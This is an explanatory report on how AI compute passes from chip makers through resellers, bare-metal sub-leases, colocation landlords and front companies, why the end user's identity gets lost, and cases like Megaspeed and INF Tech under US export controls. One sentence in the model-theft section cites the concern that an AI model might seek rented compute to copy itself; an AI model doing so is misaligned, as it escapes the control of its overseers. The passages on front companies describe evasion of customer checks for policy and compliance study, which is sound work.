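# Identifying the end user of rented AI compute through resellers, sub-leases and colocation

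## The parties between an AI chip and its user

AI compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers, and many developers rent it. The owner of the chips sells time on them to a customer, who may use it or resell it, and later buyers may resell it too. The end user is the person or organization whose programs run on the chips. Several contracts may separate the end user from the owner, the two may be in different countries, and the owner may not know the end user's name. Identifying end users means following those contracts and checking what each party has declared about itself and its customers.

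So many developers rent mainly because training AI takes so much compute. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) cite a 55-million-fold growth in training compute since 2010, far faster than hardware became cheaper. They conclude that most AI developers cannot practically build and maintain their own data centers.

### From the chip maker to the end user

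The chain starts with a chip maker such as NVIDIA, the US company that designs many of the leading AI processors. It sells to server makers, distributors and some of the largest cloud companies. Server makers, among them Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, build the chips into servers and sell them to whoever will install them. Distributors buy in bulk and usually sell to smaller hardware dealers, who sell to the final buyer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names three major distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) and describes the dealers below them as a diffuse network of small firms around the world.

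Uncertainty about the final customer begins when the chip is sold, before anyone rents it. NVIDIA distinguishes direct customers, who buy from the company, from indirect customers, who buy through the direct ones. Three direct customers together accounted for 54% of its revenue in the quarter ending April 26, 2026. Its figures for indirect customers are estimates based on purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. It also assigns revenue to countries by the location of the direct customer's headquarters, which may not be where the end customer is. According to NVIDIA's *Segment Information* for fiscal year 2026, an estimated 76% of the data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

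The chips' owner is whoever buys the servers and keeps title to them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that five very large technology companies, often called hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It thinks the next most important owners are probably the neoclouds, younger cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. An owner can run a cloud service on its servers or lease whole servers to a company that will.

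A colocation landlord sells floor space, electricity and cooling to the owner or lessee of the servers, and need not own any chips. Neoclouds are frequent tenants. *Neoclouds*, from the newsletter measuredai, describes one that has a $100 billion order book and operates in rented space. NVIDIA is also a tenant, and expects to begin leases worth $32.4 billion in future payments by fiscal year 2033, mostly for data centers to support its own research and development. Some data center landlords also own the equipment, which they buy and lease to the customers in their halls. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, covers this arrangement in its advice on contracts.

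The cloud operator runs the machines and sells access to them over a network. When the customer chooses what software runs, the service is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, sells IaaS through committed contracts and on a pay-as-you-go basis. Under a committed contract, the customer reserves a fixed amount of capacity and pays for it whether or not they use it. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives the average length of these contracts as about five years. CoreWeave also offers "bare metal" machines, which come without a hypervisor, the software layer that providers usually use to divide a server among customers. Whether a machine has a hypervisor has some effect on how much the operator can observe.

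Resellers and brokers sit between the operator and the user. A reseller buys capacity in its own name and sells it to customers under its own contracts and invoices. A broker introduces a buyer to a seller for a fee, usually without holding the capacity. The difference matters for identification because a brokered deal gives the operator a contract with the broker's client, while a resale gives it a contract with the reseller and none with the person using the machines.

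A tenant rents servers or data center space, and a sub-tenant rents some of it from the tenant. The end user is the last party in the chain and sells no compute, though it may sell a product that depends on compute. In the case of a chatbot, the end user is the company whose model answers questions, and the people who type them are its customers.

### Why the layers exist

Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025) described a chain of this kind in June 2025, citing unnamed sources. CoreWeave would supply capacity to Google's cloud business, and Google would sell it to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. All three companies declined to comment. OpenAI already had a five-year, $11.9 billion contract directly with CoreWeave, so it would be reaching the same operator by two routes, one of them through a competitor. The chain arose because OpenAI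 needed more compute than any one supplier was giving it and the companies in between had their own reasons to take part, not because anyone was trying to hide.

One of those reasons was finance. Microsoft had provided about 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and a second large customer would reduce that dependence. Reuters also reported that industry insiders thought a partner with Google's resources helps a young company borrow on better terms. Better terms are a substantial advantage in a business where companies pay for chips long before they earn the money back. In 2026, CoreWeave secured a single loan facility of $8.5 billion with an investment-grade rating. If a developer has little credit history, a supplier may deal with it only through an established company that promises to pay.

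Large cloud companies also rent outside capacity because it is faster than building their own. Data centers take years to build, and demand has grown faster than construction. Alphabet, Google's parent, called its rented capacity a bridge while it builds more of its own, according to Creative Strategies' *The Hyperscaler Capacity Partner Hierarchy*, and it pays a premium to serve customers now. Microsoft made deals for additional capacity with two smaller clouds, Lambda and the Australian firm Iren, on a single day in November 2025, according to The Information's *Coreweave* page. Microsoft also rents some of the capacity it gets from neoclouds to its own customers, Epoch AI notes, which makes it a reseller as well.

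Long commitments also produce spare capacity. A company that has promised to pay for a block of servers for five years, and then cancels a project, must keep paying for servers it isn't using. It can recover some of the money by sub-letting them if its contract allows. Resellers also serve customers who want a local supplier. A hospital group in Brazil might need an invoice in reais, a contract under Brazilian law and support in Portuguese. A small operator in Texas is unlikely to offer any of these, but a Brazilian reseller can provide them and collect any unpaid bills.

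A long chain is thus weak evidence of wrongdoing. It does make it harder to know who is at the end.

### Four questions about a customer

Know your customer (KYC) is the duty or practice of verifying who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with a service. KYC developed in finance to combat money laundering and terrorist funding, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats extending it to cloud compute as a natural next step. For compute, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the customer's identity, beneficial owners (the natural persons who ultimately own or control it), key personnel and stated purpose. These details describe the applicant for an account reasonably well but leave open whether the applicant will be the one using the machines, so it helps to divide the work into four questions.

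The party that signs the contract is a legal person with a name, a registration number and an address, which a company register or an identity document will often confirm. However, companies are cheap to set up, and a genuine registration proves only that the company exists.

Under US export rules for advanced chips, who owns and controls the signer is decisive. In guidance of May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which writes and enforces US export controls, restated a license requirement that depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A firm registered in Singapore with a parent in Shanghai counts as Chinese for this purpose. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters in high-risk cases collect the ownership structure, with shareholding percentages, and the names of directors and top executives.

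A direct customer who signs the contract may also be the user, but a reseller is never the user of the part of the service it sells on. BIS has made this gap between signer and user a warning sign. One red flag in its May 2025 guidance, as quoted by Morgan Lewis, is an IaaS provider that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

A customer's name and ownership don't show what it will use the compute for, since the same laboratory can model proteins for a vaccine or for a weapon. The usual check compares the declared purpose with the customer's known line of business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biological research lab with unusually high compute use. They rate this kind of check low in effectiveness because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business matches the declared purpose.

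In the chain that Reuters described, Google signed the contract with CoreWeave, and Google's parent is a listed US company whose ownership is well known. CoreWeave could establish both facts without learning anything about OpenAI. Everyone in that chain already knew of OpenAI's role, but if an unknown reseller took Google's place, the operator could have complete and accurate records on the reseller without knowing who used the chips.

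### Why the answers matter

Export controls are the most pressing reason to identify the end user. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a company there can use a chip without possessing it. In November 2026 BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop buyers from getting around those restrictions through data centers in third countries. Since November 19, the rule has extended export licensing to data centers that rent significant compute to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register also requires companies that receive chips licensed for export to China to screen their customers to prevent remote access by unauthorized parties.

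Sanctions, by contrast, target particular people and organizations. A provider screens its customers against government lists, but this is of little use if it knows only the reseller's name.

US policymakers' original concern about cloud customers was cybercrime. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Fist, 2024) traces the customer identification rules that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 to a 2021 executive order on foreign hackers' use of rented US servers. The proposal would have required US cloud providers to identify their customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. For preventing cybercrime, small customers matter as much as large ones, since an attack on a company's network may need only a few ordinary servers. Fist points out that, among large customers, anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can also afford false papers and shell companies.

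A further reason is the theft of AI models. Model weights are a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, and a thief who copies them from a developer has most of what the developer spent its money to make. To use the copy, the thief has to run it on hardware. A computer calculates with billions of these numbers to produce each fragment of text, and for usable speed they must be held in fast memory beside the processors. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which is too much for one current AI chip but fits on one or two eight-chip servers. A state with its own data centers can run such a model unaided. A thief without them has to buy chips, break into someone else's or rent, and renting is quick and needs little money up front. The order might be too small to be caught by checks that look only for large training runs, and it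 might come from a company inside the United States, which controls on exports to China would not cover. BIS's November rule also removed the export classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster note. The provider's customer check is therefore one of the few times an outsider deals with the thief. Egan and Heim also raise the possibility that an AI model might seek compute in order to copy itself, and want providers to make sure that whoever obtains access is a legitimate legal entity.

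### Known customers, unasked questions and deception

Public argument about Chinese companies and rented chips tends to run together three situations that call for different responses.

In a lawful rental to a known foreign customer, the operator knows who the user is and who owns it, and has any license the deal requires. Morgan Lewis stressed in February 2026 that US law contained no comprehensive ban on Chinese access to data centers. The November rule introduced a licensing requirement above a threshold of compute. Whether such rentals are wise is a question of policy, since the user has already been identified. Egan and Heim thought a blanket ban would be worse than allowing them, partly because a provider can cut off a remote customer at any moment, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. The law is not always clear, though, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions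 about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

In some chains, nobody asks who the end user is. The operator checks the reseller, the reseller checks that the payment cleared, and no one lies. The end user may be lawful or may be a company under sanctions, and no one in the chain can tell which. The law gives mixed incentives to ask. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a chip maker or server maker is not liable for what happens after a resale unless it has "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the goods, which by itself would reward not asking. But BIS guidance forbids "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to steer customers away from discussing end use, and the legal definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of diversion. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to a $140 million penalty on that basis, the first settlement of its kind according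 to Morgan Lewis.

In a chain set up to deceive, the parties can have an answer to every question, but some of those answers will be false. US prosecutors alleged an elaborate example in a 2026 indictment of three men with ties to Super Micro, which Avellar and Grunewald summarize. The defendants allegedly helped to smuggle servers to China and put non-working replicas in their place, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to deceive inspectors. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. The case concerns smuggled hardware, but parties in a rental chain can practice similar deception at lower cost with a front company, a plausible website and a signed statement of use.

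If nobody in the chain has asked who the end user is, asking more questions will usually identify them, because honest parties can answer. A deceptive party will mostly answer the same questions with more documents, so the operator needs evidence that did not come from the customer. The two kinds of chain may look the same to the operator, and they can overlap. For example, a front company does not need to fool the operator if it can rent from a reseller who never asks who the end user is.

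## Mapping a rental chain and what each party can see

Someone trying to find the end user of a set of chips can start by drawing the rental chain, with a box for each party and lines for the dealings between them. There are five things to follow, and their records are kept in different places.

- Contracts show who has promised what to whom. Each one normally names only the parties that signed it, so nobody in a long chain is likely to hold the full set.
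- Accounts show whom a provider's computer system treats as the customer. An account can carry one company's name even if another company opened it.
- Payments show who sends the invoices and who settles them. The money may come from a parent company or reseller that never touches the machines.
- Administrator rights show who can install software and create logins for other people. The holder of the master login and the people who sign in every day may work for different companies.
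- Physical custody shows who houses the servers, and who can open the cage and unplug them.

A rental chain is easiest to map starting from the chips, because servers have serial numbers and an address. Each line of the map also needs a note of its evidence, since a bank record is more reliable than the customer's word. Avellar and Grunewald expect that checking shipping and sales documents alone would catch only evaders of low to moderate sophistication, because more sophisticated ones can forge the documents.

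In a direct rental, the contract, account, payments and logins all lead to one company. In longer chains they lead to different companies, often for ordinary commercial reasons, and the end user's name usually goes missing at the point where they split.

### Cloud resale

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets partner companies resell its services in two ways. DeMuth and McCormick, in *AWS Control Tower Best Practices for AWS Solution Providers*, explain that the partner is responsible for the AWS bill in both. The two differ in who owns the accounts. AWS considers the owner to be whoever accepted its customer agreement and holds the email address of the root user, the master login.

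Under the end-customer account model, the partner owns a payer account, which receives the bill, and the customer owns the linked accounts where the work runs. AWS's *Program Guide for End Customers* (2024), written for sales through distributors, specifies that a linked account uses the customer's legal name, email domain and root credentials but the distributor's billing and tax details. AWS therefore has a record of the customer even though the customer never pays AWS. The partner may have supplied that record, however, because it can open the account itself with the customer's written approval. DeMuth and McCormick say the customer then effectively signs AWS's agreement, as long as its name and email domain are on the account.

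Under the solution provider account model, the partner owns every account and gives its customers access. Similarly, some distributors in AWS's distribution program give customers access to accounts the distributors own, and the program guide's rules on names do not apply to that arrangement. One payer account can also cover several customers. In these cases AWS has the partner's name, payments and master login, but even after a single resale it does not have the end user's name unless the partner reports it separately.

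Since November 2025, partners have also been able to take over a customer's bill while the customer keeps full control of its management account (AWS, 2025). Payment records then point to the partner, while administrator rights point to the customer. AWS's *Best practices* recommends that each group of accounts billed this way serve only one customer's workloads, which would at least prevent several users from sharing one record.

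How much a reseller can see depends partly on an account setting. In AWS's consolidated billing mode, a distributor sees only usage and invoices. In "all features" mode, it has full control over what the customer's accounts can do and may be able to read the customer's content. A distributor can hold the master (root) login without being the user. TD SYNNEX (2025), for example, keeps root passwords in a vault, uses them only for tasks that require them, and creates a separate login for the customer.

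Microsoft's partners must create a customer record before they can sell anything. Microsoft asks for the customer's exact legal name and full address, according to *How to add a new customer record in Partner Center*, and blocks new purchases while it verifies the customer, which typically takes three business days or fewer. An indirect reseller, which buys through a distributor, cannot create the record, so its distributor must. The distributor also gives Microsoft the name, email address, phone number and company of the person who accepted Microsoft's customer agreement. Creating the record produces an administrator login for the customer and a link through which the reseller can receive its own administrator rights, according to Microsoft's *Create a customer*.

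Microsoft also requires a company registration number for customers in 24 listed countries. The list includes Thailand but not Singapore or Malaysia, though Avellar and Grunewald name all three as places with a high risk of chip diversion. They are concerned with smuggled hardware, not cloud accounts, but the same shell companies could smuggle chips and open cloud accounts.

Both programs can collect the name of a customer who buys through one reseller. Neither is designed to collect the names of that customer's own customers, so if the company on record is a consultancy or another reseller, the record won't include its clients.

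### Bare-metal leases and sub-leases

A bare-metal lease gives one customer the whole of a physical machine. The US customer identification rule proposed in January 2024 would have covered these "dedicated" services as well as virtual machines, as Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* shows. The lessor, often a neocloud, signs a lease for a number of servers, opens an account for the lessee, invoices it monthly and hands over the credentials. The lessee then installs its chosen operating system and controls every login to it.

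To sub-lease, the lessee signs a second contract, sets its own price, collects the money and creates logins for the sub-tenant. The lessor doesn't have to do anything, and its systems still show the same servers, account and payer as before. The lessor doesn't learn the sub-tenant's name unless the contract requires the lessee to ask before sub-letting and the lessee complies.

A cloud reseller that uses the end-customer model has to enter a name in AWS's system because AWS controls account creation. But a bare-metal lessee controls account creation on the machine it leases.

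### Colocation

The agreement that Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies, uses for US federal customers shows what records such a company has. Equinix holds the contract and bills the customer or a "billing partner" such as a reseller. The customer keeps a list of people who may enter its space, and anyone accompanying a listed person may also enter. Equinix has no login to the servers.

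Equinix's agreement forbids customers to sub-license their space without written consent, so Equinix may learn of a sub-tenant who wants a cage or a rack. That restriction covers physical space, not remote access to servers. A cloud firm can rent its machines to a thousand users who never enter the building, and the visitor list will contain only the technicians. The landlord's contract therefore names the owner of the servers but not the end user.

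Equinix also states that it does not manage or monitor customers' equipment, or monitor the cross connects, the cables that join one customer's equipment to another's. It installs those cables, so it can know that two tenants are connected without knowing what data passes between them. Its staff will label or inventory machines at the customer's request, but only by looking at and handling them, without accessing data. According to CoreSite's *How Colocation Supports Compliance in Hybrid IT*, CoreSite's tenants are likewise responsible for their servers and everything on them, while CoreSite handles power, cooling, connectivity and physical security, and keeps a detailed log of visitors.

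Landlords measure electricity because they charge for it and an overloaded circuit can fail. Equinix's *IBX Policies* include one on metered power, and Digital Realty's *Colocation Service Availability Metric* tells customers not to draw more than 80% of their primary power allotment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls facility power a coarse proxy for compute activity. A landlord can tell from its meters that a tenant's racks are under heavy load day and night, but not who is using them.

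A landlord's terms can cover users it may not know about. Equinix's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) applies to anyone who gets access through a customer and makes the customer responsible for what they do, but it does not require Equinix to monitor. The sanctions clause in a contract that Equinix (2020) signed with Transport for London, the city's transport authority, is narrower. It requires that the customer not be under a US or EU embargo, or owned or controlled by someone who is, and does not mention the customer's own customers.

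A rental chain may have more than one landlord. Verizon's *Equinix Colocation Resale* (2024) describes a service in which Verizon resells Equinix's space, adding a link between the data center and the customer. Equinix also leases some of its buildings. Law Insider's *Common use of Colocation Clause in Contracts* includes a lease clause that lets a tenant bring in colocation customers without the building owner's consent, so the owner may know even less about those customers than the data center operator does.

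### Brokers and front companies

When a broker only makes an introduction, the operator still learns the buyer's name. The broker may hold it back until the operator agrees to pay a fee, but the operator then signs with the buyer directly, opens the account, sends the invoices and issues the logins. The broker's correspondence can also be useful, since the broker may know what the buyer first asked for and who else turned the buyer down. The end user's name is missing from the operator's records only if the broker signs in its own name or introduces a buyer that is itself an intermediary.

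A front company can hide the end user from the first sale onward. If it buys servers with the end user's money, the seller invoices the front company and keeps on file its registration, a delivery address and a signed statement of end use. The front company then rents data center space in its own name and gives the end user's engineers the administrator logins. The records held outside the front company are consistent because they all name the front company instead of the end user.

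BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises sellers to record the customer's role in the transaction and whether it will use the chips, stock them, resell them or rent them out. If the customer is not the end user, the seller should also get the name and address of the known end user. BIS also suggests getting a written statement from the data center that the end user is authorized to operate there. A data center could give that statement in good faith about a front company that is its tenant.

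A front company can sign contracts and pay bills with very few staff, but someone has to operate the servers. Administrator rights therefore lead to the real user more often than any other part of the arrangement. However, the front company controls the list of logins.

### What each party observes

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) divides the data available to compute providers into five groups, based on interviews and the privacy policies of large and small companies. Customer information includes names, billing addresses, card details and the IP addresses people connect from. Billing data covers the type of hardware and the hours of use. Cluster-level data includes power consumption and traffic between servers, while node-level data describes how busy the chips and their memory are. The last group is the customer's code and data, which providers typically cannot inspect, by design.

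The groups also differ in how easily customers can falsify them. Customers can fake much of their identity information. They can also disguise a cluster's activity, though probably with some loss of performance, but they can hardly alter the billing data. A provider's records are therefore more reliable about how much compute was used than about who used it.

The table gives the usual position of each party. Individual contracts and technical setups can change it.

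| Party | Name | Payment | Network traffic | Power draw | Chip usage | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware seller | Buyer, and any end user the buyer declares | Purchase price | None after delivery | None | None | None |
| Colocation landlord | Tenant and visitors | Rent and power charges | Cables installed, but not their traffic | Metered | None | None |
| Bare-metal lessor | Lessee | Lease payments | Volumes and outside addresses, if it runs the network | Often per server | Hours rented; activity only with suitable monitoring | None |
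| Operator of virtual machines | Account holder | Account's payer | Volumes and addresses | Per server | Hours, and often activity | Not normally the customer's code |
| Managed-service operator | Account holder | Account's payer | Requests to the service | Only if it runs the servers | Detailed | Its own software, plus logs of use |
| Cloud reseller | Its own customer | Its own customer's payments | Usually none | None | Billed usage | None, unless it has administrator rights |
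| Broker | The parties it introduces | Its commission | None | None | None | None |

A bare-metal lessor has a limited view because the most informative measurements, such as how busy each chip is, come from software on the server. That software normally runs in the operating system, which the customer controls, or in a hypervisor beneath it, which a bare-metal server may not have. The lessor still controls the network switches, the power supply and usually a small management controller, which lets it restart a server and read its temperature. Some hardware also reports chip activity through that controller, but only if the lessor has set this up.

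In a managed service, the operator runs the software and the customer sends it requests, so an operator that hosts a language model knows which model is running, how many requests each account makes and how much text passes in and out. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a comparable case in which a vendor supplies AI agents to many clients. Each client sees a filtered record of its own activity, and only the vendor can see patterns across clients. For customers who rent hardware and run models themselves, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that monitoring content might need advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a machine processes it.

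The vendor of a managed service may be renting bare-metal servers. The vendor then keeps the detailed logs, and the owner of the chips sees the vendor as one large customer.

Heim and Egan (2023) note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a cloud provider can keep checking who its users are, which a chip seller cannot do after the sale. This holds when the provider deals directly with the user. A bare-metal lessor in a sub-leased chain can still switch off the servers, but it doesn't know the name of the user it would cut off.

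### A worked example

In a hypothetical rental chain, a cloud firm owns 1,024 Nvidia Blackwell chips, in 128 servers of eight, and keeps them in a colocation hall. It leases 64 of the servers, with 512 chips, to a reseller as bare metal. The reseller sub-leases all 64 to a consultancy. The consultancy is acting for an AI developer it has promised not to name, and the developer's engineers log in and train a model.

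| Party | Has contracts with | Is paid by | Logins on file | User according to its file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Cloud firm | Cloud firm | None | Cloud firm |
| Cloud firm | Landlord, reseller | Reseller | Reseller's administrators | Reseller's unnamed customers |
| Reseller | Cloud firm, consultancy | Consultancy | Consultancy's administrators | Consultancy |
| Consultancy | Reseller, developer | Developer | Developer's engineers | Developer |

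The landlord has the colocation agreement, the orders for cables, a list of the cloud firm's technicians and the power readings. An eight-chip Blackwell server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so all 128 servers would draw at most about 1.8 megawatts. BIS's 2025 guidance calls for additional scrutiny of data centers that can run 10 megawatts or more of such servers, and this installation alone would not reach that threshold.

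The cloud firm has the purchase invoices and serial numbers for its chips, the lease, the reseller's registration documents and a record of monthly payments. From the lease alone, it can calculate the most computation the chips could have done in a month, even if it doesn't know who used them. As Egan and Heim point out, providers already bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into a number of operations. In a 30-day month, 512 chips provide 368,640 chip-hours. At roughly 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each chip (at 16-bit precision), that is at most about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

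Its network equipment also carries the engineers' connections. If the engineers connect directly, their internet addresses may point to the developer. If they connect through the consultancy's office network or a commercial relay, the addresses will point to that network or relay.

The reseller has the sub-lease, the consultancy's company documents and payment records, and perhaps an email saying that the servers are for "client projects". It may also have support requests. An engineer reporting a faulty server might well sign with a work address, which would put the developer's name in the reseller's files even if nobody had asked for it. The consultancy has the developer's contract and payments, the list of engineers and the confidentiality clause. The developer may not know who owns the chips.

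On the drawing, contracts and payments pass through each company in turn. The administrator line is much shorter, running from the developer's engineers to the servers through logins that the consultancy set up. The developer has no part in physical custody.

### How a name gets lost

Identification can quickly become unreliable along such a chain. As an illustration not based on measurements, suppose that each party that receives the end user's correct name passes it on correctly with the same probability *p*. After *n* links, the probability that the name is still correct is *p<sup>n</sup>*.

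If *p* is 90% per link, the consultancy has the developer's name in 90% of chains, the reseller in 81%, the cloud firm in 73% and the landlord, after four links, in about 66%. The landlord's share rises to 96% if *p* is 99% and falls to 24% if *p* is 70%.

Links are rarely equally reliable, and a chain can be no more reliable than its worst link. If three links pass on the end user's name 99% of the time and the fourth does so 20% of the time, the name gets through about 19% of chains. Perfecting the three good links would raise that only to 20%, whereas improving the bad one to 60% would raise it to 58%. In the example, the bad link is probably the consultancy, which has promised to keep the name confidential.

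The calculation also assumes that links fail independently. This is wrong if one person controls both the reseller and the consultancy, if every contract copies the same confidentiality clause, or if someone designed the whole chain to deceive. Suppose again that each of the four links fails in 10% of all chains. The name survives in 66% of chains if the failures are independent, 90% if they always occur together, and 60% if no two ever occur in the same chain.

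The 90% result overstates how often the user can be identified in the chains that matter most. If 900 of 1,000 chains are honest throughout and 100 exist to hide the user, identifying the user in all of the honest chains and none of the others gives an average success rate of 90%. Matching records don't help much either when each party has copied the name from the party before it, because four files with the same name may all rest on one false statement.

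Shortening the path makes the cloud firm more likely to get the developer's correct name. In the example, the name passes through three links, so if each link is 90% reliable, the chance that it arrives correctly is 73%. If the cloud firm dealt directly with whoever logs in, as AWS can when the end customer owns its account, there would be only one link and the chance would rise to 90%.

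## What documented rental chains show

Unlike the cloud firm in the worked example, the company running the machines knew who its user was in most of the large rentals that journalists have documented. Sometimes it had the user lined up before it bought the chips. The chip maker, the authorities or the public did not know who the user was. In other cases the provider seems not to have known, but the best-documented of these involve ordinary cloud accounts.

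Most of the evidence is news reporting, much of it based on unnamed sources. The deals predate November 19, 2026, when the remote access rule took effect. Until then, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced Nvidia chips could usually rent them abroad legally.

### Megaspeed International

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centers across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). The reported chain runs from Nvidia through Aivres, a server maker in California, to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Megaspeed then rented capacity to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

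Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese gaming and cloud business. It was renamed in March 2023, when ownership passed to a company named after Alice Huang, then its managing director. That November, a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its only shareholder, according to company register records reported in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026). Swiftdata and Megaspeed have the same sole director.

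Swiftdata's registered address is a unit that an interior design firm says it has occupied for over four years. The firm's co-founder told Liang that he did not know Swiftdata or Megaspeed. A year earlier, New York Times reporters had visited the address of Megaspeed's owner and found an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach the director (*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, 2025). Small companies often register at an accountant's or company secretary's address, and Swiftdata has the same company secretary as the design firm, so neither visit proves that somebody else is behind Swiftdata.

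The New York Times also reported that the owners of 7Road, Megaspeed's former parent, include China's central government and several local governments. If Megaspeed had remained part of the 7Road group, its chip purchases would have broken US law.

Those purchases were very large for a company of its size. Malaysian trade records show more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025, worth nearly $2 billion. Liang cites a later Bloomberg count of at least $4.6 billion by November 2025. Megaspeed's total assets grew from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and its liabilities grew by nearly the same amount, so others funded almost all of the expansion. Megaspeed did not explain where the money came from, according to Thairath Online's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

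Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US*, 2026). In return, Apex took some of the companies' assets as security. The same person said such prepayments are common between data center firms and their customers.

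Corporate records support the security arrangement. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) describes an agreement dated June 18, 2024, in which Speedmatrix pledged specified computer and network equipment to Apex. Nine days later, according to the trade records, Speedmatrix imported $25.4 million of servers containing Nvidia chips. The Financial Times described the pledge as covering Speedmatrix's entire business. Culper Research, a short-seller that stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged that Alibaba may have financed the chip purchases through Apex.

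The payment records in this chain are a better guide to the user than the share register, because they lead to Alibaba rather than to a little-known Singapore company. They do not prove that Alibaba owned or controlled Megaspeed, since a customer can pay in advance and take security over a supplier's machines without running the supplier.

Nvidia's checks focused on who owned Megaspeed. A spokesman told The New York Times in October 2025 that Nvidia's compliance team had determined that Megaspeed was "wholly owned and operated by a company based and headquartered outside China," with no Chinese shareholders. The company register seems to support this, at least for the shareholder of record. But ownership does not show who rented the chips, and a human resources manager at Megaspeed's office told a reporter that most of the clients were Chinese.

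US officials separately suspected that some of the chips had left the data centers and gone on to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. A BIS official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site in September 2024, and people familiar with the inspection said that Nvidia products there were still in boxes. Unopened boxes are suspicious because a company can show the goods to an inspector and then ship them elsewhere, but they could also mean that installation at a new site was running late.

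In June 2025, US and Singapore authorities checked Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to a joint statement by the US Justice and Commerce departments quoted by AsiaOne. That October, Nvidia confirmed to The New York Times that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but did not say why. It also said that its employees had visited that week, found no evidence of diversion, and seen "a small commercial cloud". By then, Megaspeed's affiliates had imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware.

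Tom's Hardware reported that Bridge Data Centres, a data center landlord owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed as a tenant while seeking billions of dollars for its own expansion. Its lenders' opinion may have influenced the decision as much as any evidence about the chips.

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and several Megaspeed subsidiaries on its Entity List. US companies need a license to deal with a listed firm, and the government is likely to refuse it (Liang 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). The department cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diversion, a ground that does not require proof that diversion took place.

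Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous and said Apex had never diverted controlled chips. No authority has found that Megaspeed broke export rules. Megaspeed said in October 2025 that it was complying fully with those rules. By November 2026 the company was investigating whether it had complied, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore's inquiry, open since February 2025, concerns possible false declarations in the purchase of servers.

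### INF Tech and ByteDance

The rental to INF Tech is simpler, and the reporting leaves less doubt about it. A Wall Street Journal investigation in late 2025 found that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, had access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta.

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, the same server maker that supplied Megaspeed. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, which rented the capacity to INF Tech, a Chinese company. According to PC Gamer, Indosat bought the servers only after it had secured INF Tech as a customer. Indosat therefore knew who the user would be before it bought them.

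Tom's Hardware reported that lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, though some people worried that blacklisted companies might do the same. The chips stayed in Jakarta and INF Tech used them over a network, although PC Gamer describes them as having made their way to China.

The server maker, Aivres, is the most awkward party in this chain because of its ties to Inspur, a Chinese technology company on the Entity List since 2023. PC Gamer reports that Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent, while The New York Times, citing the data firm WireScreen, calls Aivres Inspur's US subsidiary. Nvidia needs a special license to sell to Inspur, but legal experts told the Times that Aivres could buy freely because it is based in California and records its sales as a US company. A check on the end user would have missed the connection to Inspur because the server maker comes earlier in the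 chain.

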